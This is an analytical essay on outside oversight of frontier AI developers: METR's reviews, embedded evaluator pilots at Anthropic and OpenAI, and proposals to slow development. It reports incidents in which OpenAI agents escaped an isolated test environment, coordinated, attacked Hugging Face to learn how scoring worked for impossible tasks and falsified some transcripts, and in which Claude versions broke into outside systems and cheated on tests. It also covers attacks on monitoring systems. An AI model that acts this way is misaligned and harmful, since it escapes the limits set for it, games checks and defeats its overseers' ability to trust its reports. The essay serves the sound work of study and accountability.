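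Some critics think METR is too close to the companies for any such work to count as a check. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks independence and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

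The point about authority is correct. The record on independence is mixed. About a month after the essay appeared, METR published its harshest judgement yet of an Anthropic report, even though Anthropic held a veto over it. But METR also agreed with the company's overall conclusion in every review from October 2025 to November 2026. The risk may have been low each time, but a reviewer reluctant to cross Anthropic could have reached the same conclusions. METR's repeated agreement is therefore less reassuring than the same verdict from a body that did not need the company's permission.

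### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation was different because the harm had already happened. Two of the three investigators came from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, for which METR accepted free model use but no fee. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days at the end of July. It invited the investigators back in early August after they raised questions in their first draft about how the company had assembled the data. In mid-August, after they described in a second draft what was still missing, OpenAI invited them again and provided a fuller set of records.

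METR thought this wider access greatly strengthened its findings, and one correction supports that view. The investigators had assumed that a label appearing throughout the agents' messages was the name of a project phase. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, they might have published a wrong account of how the agents had coordinated.

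When OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The outsiders' report, published on 26 August, added that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received test tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, and less to steal answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

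These findings suggest practical remedies, such as checking that a test can be solved before giving it to thousands of agents. Five days after METR published the findings, Anthropic included that check in its new practices for outside testers. Anthropic may not have taken the idea from METR, since it had incidents of its own to learn from, but the example shows how a public account of one company's accident could be useful to its rivals.

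It is hard to say how much the public would have learned without the outside investigators, because OpenAI's own report drew partly on their work. OpenAI's engineers had the same records and might have reached the same conclusions, but the investigators had less reason to play down what they found and could say openly where the evidence was weak.

There were several such weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

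OpenAI's control over the text also affected what METR could publish. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase others. METR says the public report notes any other removals that were important to its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators adjusted structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR's admitted worry about discouraging future invitations could have had the most effect on these adjustments. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot compare the drafts to judge for themselves.

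The narrow scope is a more serious limitation than the edits. OpenAI let the investigators study the period from 26 June to 13 July, which covered the attack itself. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or whether its repairs would work. A developer's interests are most likely to differ from the public's on those last two questions.

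### The break-in that Anthropic had missed

Anthropic gave METR wider terms for investigating the incidents Anthropic had disclosed in July. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement also produced a result before METR began investigating.

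Anthropic found the incidents it announced in July by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. In August, while assembling material for METR, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained one further incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a hacking test. Anthropic informed those affected and then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

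Of the effects of outside scrutiny in these cases, this one is the most likely to be a change in conduct that would not otherwise have happened when it did. Anthropic had finished its search and published the results, so without METR's visit it would have had less reason to look again. The victims of the January break-in learned of it as a result. Anthropic also reconsidered its July explanation of the incidents, which was that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were too ready to explain away evidence to the contrary and too willing to risk harm to finish a task, and it has added pre-release tests for both faults. But Anthropic credits its own further analysis for this rethinking, and METR had not yet investigated at the time.

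METR had warned about this kind of gap in its first review, in October 2025. It advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, because a statement that the company had found nothing worrying would otherwise be unconvincing. Yet METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 the following March was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. The January break-in had already happened by then, but neither organisation knew. It involved an early version of the model in a test without the usual safeguards, so METR's statement about public use was still correct. But the March review also listed the clearest misbehaviour METR knew of in Opus 4.6, such as cheating on tests, and a break-in at a real organisation would have been the most serious item on that list.

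## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Anthropic had not noticed the January break-in either, so METR could not have learned about it by asking the company. An outsider working on site with access to Anthropic's records might have found it by searching the transcripts. People in the field call such outsiders embedded evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI both began to admit them in the autumn of 2026, on terms that differ considerably and that no law requires either company to keep.

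### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. METR (2026) published one such evaluation, of Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. To judge how well the model could do AI research, METR relied mainly on what it knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also run its own tests for 10 business days and read the model's reasoning. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on it.

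Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and cover too little. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a developer is using a model only internally, when a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which a tester can't learn by questioning the model. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so no test of a final version could have caught it.

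Two short exercises in 2026 suggest that access to internal systems helps evaluators find faults. METR's *Updates* records that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had also found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. Customers don't use these systems, so a tester with only the finished product could not have attacked them.

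### From pledge to contract

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (quoted by SE Gyges), Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The outsiders would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to it whether or not its rivals followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

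On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first partner. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work of attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. It also says that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to pay for them.

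A team from METR followed in October. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it will show the material to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, and had begun talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

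On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called a first phase. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will search the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

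OpenAI presented the four agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires an outside auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz accepts that they may satisfy the Accord and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to choose any. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, which OpenAI did not mention. Transluce's description of its access supports his argument. OpenAI may still fulfill the pledge. It and Transluce intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, though they have not settled the details.

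### The terms side by side

The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots. "No term found" means no public statement on the point has turned up, though the contract may well cover it.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | Number not given |
| Duration | "Ongoing", according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
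| What they can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected public and unreleased models, including versions saved during training; training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who decides on further access | No term found | No term found | OpenAI |
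| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts free use of models | No term found | None; OpenAI covers computing costs and lends equipment and workspace |
| Approval of staff | No term found | No term found | OpenAI must approve them |
| Redaction right | Anthropic may require redactions in predefined categories, but has no veto | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
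| Results on internal-only models | No term found | No term found | Transluce may not publish them |
| Escalation of disputes | No term found | No term found | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

METR has the widest access of the three. Its terms at Anthropic, described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), are also better than those of most of its earlier reviews, which Anthropic could veto. However, Anthropic decides whether information falls within the predefined categories, so the protection depends on how the company interprets them.

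METR will be able to set its own priorities and design its own experiments at OpenAI, but only within one training run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. If the worst behaviour happened in a smaller run, METR would probably not see it. According to Mowshowitz, some former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions of the pilots unacceptable, and others have criticised the limits on access.

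### Transluce's six weeks

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in enough detail to show how a finding would be passed on. Before the work starts, OpenAI screens Transluce's proposed staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest concerns. Those who pass work on OpenAI's premises. They can read the models' raw chains of thought and a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and can run some of their own tests. Transluce says this is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

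The team has to ask to see anything else, and OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A refusal therefore has a downside for OpenAI, although a small one if few people read that part of the report.

Suppose one of OpenAI's tests catches nine lies in ten from a released model but only three in ten from an internal-only one. Transluce could publish the first figure but not the second. It could say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, which would alert careful readers that something was missing, but other readers would think the test worked. The restriction covers the models that outsiders are least able to examine in other ways, and access to those models was much of the reason for wanting embedded evaluators.

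OpenAI's board would learn more. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and may take any dispute that OpenAI's executives don't settle directly to that committee. In the invented case, the committee would see both figures and could ask why the company was relying on a test that missed most of the lies. This arrangement resembles the nuclear industry's INPO, whose inspectors were franker once their reports stopped circulating. But INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant, whereas here any consequences for OpenAI depend on what the committee does with the report.

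### AEF-1 and the right to publish the conditions

Transluce will describe the conditions of its work using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. A common standard should make evaluations easier to compare, since readers could see which protections one evaluator had and another lacked. METR's report on four rival developers was an early use of AEF-1, and SecureBio has also adopted it.

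AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, applies similar thinking to work inside companies. It came out on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, welcomed the calls for embedded evaluators from Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and asked for five things:

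1. Evaluators should be independent and control their own reports. A developer should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
2. Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings, evidence and terms, and to speak freely to the board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
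4. Developers should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

OpenAI's pilots do well on the second condition, and Transluce's unpaid work, editorial control and access to the board largely meet the first and third. But OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, which is a much wider category than the letter allows, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is wider still. By Transluce's own account, the pilot fails the fifth condition. The letter is not binding, and its signatories say somebody needs to codify and enforce conditions like these.

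Apollo Research has also negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. For example, Apollo may not publish anything that rests on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

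The condition protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also means that an employee's warning with no document to support it can reach the public only if OpenAI agrees. When evaluators have the right to report a refusal, readers can judge how far to trust a report, but they still cannot check the finding. METR said it could not even describe some of Anthropic's redactions in its November study clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

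### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's pledge and the four agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

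The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, the company said the problem was the manner of communication with METR, although the job was to talk to METR. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company that lets outsiders in needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and an employee with good motives can break those rules. Dismissing that employee can still frighten colleagues who have done nothing wrong. An outsider judging the case would want to know exactly what the researchers shared and whether OpenAI's policy clearly forbade it.

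OpenAI kept working with METR as an organisation after the dismissals. METR published its attack on OpenAI's monitoring system two weeks after them, and OpenAI signed up for more work with METR the following month. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, but also with the possibility that OpenAI welcomes scrutiny through official channels and punishes employees who bypass them.

Embedded evaluators depend heavily on what employees are willing to tell them. Records show what a model did, but often only an employee can explain that a test was rushed or that a manager ignored a warning. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for candid one-to-one conversations with staff and for protection of evaluators from retaliation, but none of the letter's five conditions protects the employees who talk to them. An employee at OpenAI now has a reason to check with a lawyer or a manager before answering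 an evaluator's question, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

### Testing claims or gathering evidence

Evaluators disagree about what they should do inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute each one. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not provoke models to attempt this, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt.

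A claim like the third has the advantage that a single genuine attempt would refute it. But if a search finds no attempts, that supports the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough, and Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a break-in at another organisation.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early for verification. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, because training may only have taught it to do well on the available tests. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as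 they can.

Cotra expects rival companies to learn from this evidence, since they find it hard to share details privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also check whether an evaluator's conclusions follow from the published evidence, which would expose lenient evaluators. On this view, readers need only trust that METR isn't lying about what it saw.

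Apollo and Cotra disagree less than they appear to. Both want public reports, and a company that has to state a claim precisely enough for Apollo to test has already improved on the vague claims Cotra criticizes. Both approaches need the developer's permission to publish, which is the harder problem.

METR's heavily redacted November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how much that permission matters. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Cotra's outside readers would have been most useful in that situation.

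In its review of the company's risk report, published the same day, METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic about the early warning threshold. The access therefore led to a conclusion that Anthropic might not have chosen to publish, but much of the support for it was missing. This is level one, disclosure, on the scale of constraint.

### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

SE Gyges finds Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks especially misleading. A bank cannot remove these supervisors when it dislikes their findings, because their authority comes from the law, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. SE Gyges argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

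In its Accenture announcement, Anthropic claims only that evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable", and says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. METR has likewise said that its pilot with four developers was not meant to provide robust accountability. If embedded evaluation is only a better source of information, most of the objection no longer applies. But Amodei also called it the key step in verifying promises to slow down, and revocable access is a serious weakness there because a developer about to break such a promise would have the strongest reason to end the arrangement.

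METR has good safeguards against financial conflicts of interest but weaker ones against conflicts arising from friendship. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies apart from free model use, and that it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It also has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest and disclosing those that remain. These measures do not address the social ties that METR disclosed and SE Gyges objected to.

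The field is small, so a rule against such ties as strict as the one for accountants might disqualify many of the people who understand the work. Professional ties are also common. Apollo's pilot builds on joint research in which Apollo tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own goals). That experience should help Apollo know where to look for problems, but Apollo will also be judging a company it has worked with closely.

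Small teams limit what evaluators can check. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts when it looked again for break-ins. Six people who each read one transcript a minute would need more than 600 years of eight-hour workdays to read them all. Evaluators will have to leave most of the reading to AI models, as METR did at OpenAI, where it found the models often unreliable. Money is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR, which announced in August that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. Qualified people and time inside the companies are harder to get.

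Accenture has plenty of staff and money, but also a large commercial interest in Claude. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it (Anthropic, 2025). An alarming report on Claude's safety could therefore reduce Accenture's sales. Under the letter's first condition, which rules out other significant business with the developer, Accenture should not be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic.

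Anthropic's own test of independence is easier to pass. Under it, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business but still prefer to keep it. Anthropic justifies choosing the firm by arguing that it knows how businesses use AI and will bring that knowledge to the tests. If the two companies spread their investment evenly, each would spend at least $200 million a year, far more than a donor-funded laboratory is likely to raise.

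The strict condition would also benefit some signatories' employers. Employees of METR, Transluce and SecureBio signed in a personal capacity, and their organisations would face less competition if consulting firms were ineligible. That is no reason to reject the condition, since the Gujarat trial showed how badly auditors can behave when they want to keep a client. But if only a handful of small non-profits qualified, it would be hard to put several evaluators inside every frontier developer.

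Goodfire's work with OpenAI raises the same question. Its findings will be mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some results, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire is not desperate for OpenAI's money, but the chance of another offer gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

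The evaluators share some of the critics' doubts. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if developers withhold access or resources, or give the findings little weight in their decisions. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that access needs to come with the right expertise and with consistent methods, so that results can be compared. She adds that repeating a test may require the model's weights, which a developer is very unlikely to hand over.

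The OpenAI pilots have not run long enough to resolve these doubts. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four-month one will not end before March. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on donors and on companies such as Accenture, but only a legal right of access would stop a developer from removing them after an unfavourable report.

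## Cooperation between competing developers

Frontier developers can also check one another. They know from their own work where AI models tend to fail, and they can test a rival's product as soon as it goes on sale. They already exchange information about threats, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Since July 2026, executives at several companies have also proposed slowing down together, which would constrain them far more, but none of the proposals is binding yet.

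### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's four founders have since admitted Amazon and Meta, and all six companies had board seats when the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) came out. xAI, which later signed the White House Accord, did not have one. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. Because a safety record is a condition of entry, members' higher scores for keeping their promises do not show that membership improved their behavior.

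The Forum took in $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in the next, less than a third of CAISI's budget. That would cover little testing of frontier models, but it pays for expert meetings and published guidance, which members may ignore. One piece of guidance, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on how capable in biology a model must be before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. An earlier brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a company should publish, those it should show only to trusted experts and those it should keep private.

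Most of the Frontier Model Forum's six board members work on policy or public affairs for their companies. The Forum also comments on government policy, as it did in March 2025 on the Trump administration's plans for AI. The Deepwater Horizon commission's doubt about a standard-setter that also lobbies therefore applies to the Forum, though less strongly.

Its most practical work is an agreement that members signed in March 2025 to share information about flaws in their models (such as jailbreaks), attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if OpenAI's staff discover a way of disguising questions about viruses that gets past their filters, the same disguise may well work on Claude. OpenAI can send it to Anthropic, which can block it before a criminal finds it. Sending the warning takes OpenAI very little effort, and Anthropic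 may send warnings in return.

About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures, and that this had helped them improve their models. It did not identify any of the flaws or any company that had fixed one. It also did not give the number of exchanges, although publishing that would not have helped attackers. The Forum also planned to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

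The best-documented use of the channel is commercial. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its model on a better model's answers without permission. Copying may also be a safety problem, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the companies would have wanted to stop it for commercial reasons anyway. The sharing agreement reaches level one (disclosure) on the scale of constraint, though members disclose only to each other. It has probably led to repairs as well, but outsiders cannot check this.

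### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and in August they published the results simultaneously. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All six models were already public, so the tests could not affect either company's decision to release them. OpenAI tested Claude through the public API, although both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025).

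OpenAI found the Claude models good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, though in one scenario much of the gap came from errors by the automated grader. On questions designed to tempt a model into inventing facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but invented facts more often. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it could reason before answering.

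Anthropic tested how OpenAI's models handled misuse, flattery, sabotage and threats to their own survival. It found no serious misalignment, and o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

These results do not give a fair ranking. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its staff had devised to trip up OpenAI's own models, so it expected Claude to do well. OpenAI warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions. The exercise was more useful as a source of unfamiliar questions, such as Anthropic's scenarios about whistleblowing and other subjects that OpenAI had not prioritized.

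There is little evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic changed anything as a result. OpenAI said that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5. But it had launched GPT-5 earlier that month and credited part of the improvement to its own training method. In its summary of the lessons, OpenAI did not credit Anthropic with any specific fix, and Anthropic is not known to have credited OpenAI with any fix to Claude. This collaboration is again at level one, though it gave the public more detail than the Forum does.

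There is no public sign of a second round, although OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run and hoped they would set an example. A rival has a reason to look hard for faults, whereas an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may not. But each company knew that the other would publish a report on it, which gave both a reason to be polite.

### Why a developer hesitates to slow down alone

A company loses almost nothing by sharing a jailbreak, but it may lose customers by delaying a model. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two developers each have a model nearly ready and must decide whether to delay it. The table gives one developer's profit in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

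| | If the rival waits | If the rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from waiting | 150 | 0 |
| Profit from releasing now | 250 | 100 |

Each developer earns $100 million more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn $100 million each, although each would have earned $150 million if both had waited, perhaps because a less hurried product causes fewer expensive accidents.

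A promise to wait changes this only if breaking it is risky. In the earlier example, a developer loses $300 million if somebody notices a breach. If the chance of detection is 30%, a developer that cheats while its rival waits can expect 250 − 0.3 × 300 = $160 million, more than the $150 million it would get by waiting. If the chance is 90%, it can expect to lose $20 million. Cheating becomes less profitable than waiting once the chance of detection passes one in three. Even with perfect detection, a third developer that never joined would undermine the agreement, because it could take customers from both.

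### Proposals to slow down together

Researchers had worked on this problem for years before executives took it up. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause too. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey question covered only a pause by that developer, which is easier to agree on than a pause by its rivals.

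On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei signed, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and The Decoder noted that they disagreed among themselves. The wording let people who wanted to slow down immediately sign alongside people who only wanted the option.

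In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models became that dangerous would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk.

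His plan began with embedded evaluators, the only step Anthropic committed to. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states.

In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successors without human help), and a broader means of pacing the frontier. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. He still regarded a complete stop as neither feasible nor desirable.

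OpenAI's leaders, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise the limits over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

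None of these proposals requires a developer to slow down. The staff letter is a request to the government, and Amodei's legislation is an outline. The limits Altman and Brockman want do not yet have an agreed measure or an inspector. However, some developers may be cooperating in private. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

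### How to measure a limit

Pachocki's suggested measure for OpenAI's limits is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Models actually work with fragments of words.) If it gave the words that really came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

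If a model gives the right words in a two-word passage probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a score that developers agree not to go below without proof of adequate safeguards. One advantage is that an inspector could calculate the score from a fixed set of texts without judging the quality of the model's work.

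Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer trying to stay within the limit would want a worse score, and making a model slightly worse at predicting text is much easier than making it better.

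Kaplan also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so developers could keep improving these skills while staying within the limit. Anthropic treated this stage of training as the main source of dangerous goals in its sabotage report. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore slow the safer part of training and speed up the riskier part.

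Combining perplexity with tests of hacking, biology and AI research would close some of these gaps. But developers would then have to agree on several thresholds, and each would have a reason to prefer tests on which its own models had room to improve. Kaplan's reply at least disclosed figures that Anthropic might otherwise have kept private.

### Why antitrust law treats a delay differently from a warning

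Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals, such as pacts to fix prices or sell less, almost automatically. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

If four developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, their customers would keep paying for older ones, and none of the four could win those customers over by releasing sooner. That closely resembles an agreement to restrict sales. The developers would reply that they were preventing a disaster, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in an antitrust case in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids led to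 dangerous buildings. The Court said the engineers should make that argument to Congress.

A warning about a jailbreak makes the receiving company's product safer, and the company still decides for itself what to sell, when and at what price. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing launch dates or prices is riskier because rivals could use them to coordinate their sales. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure that members comply with antitrust law.

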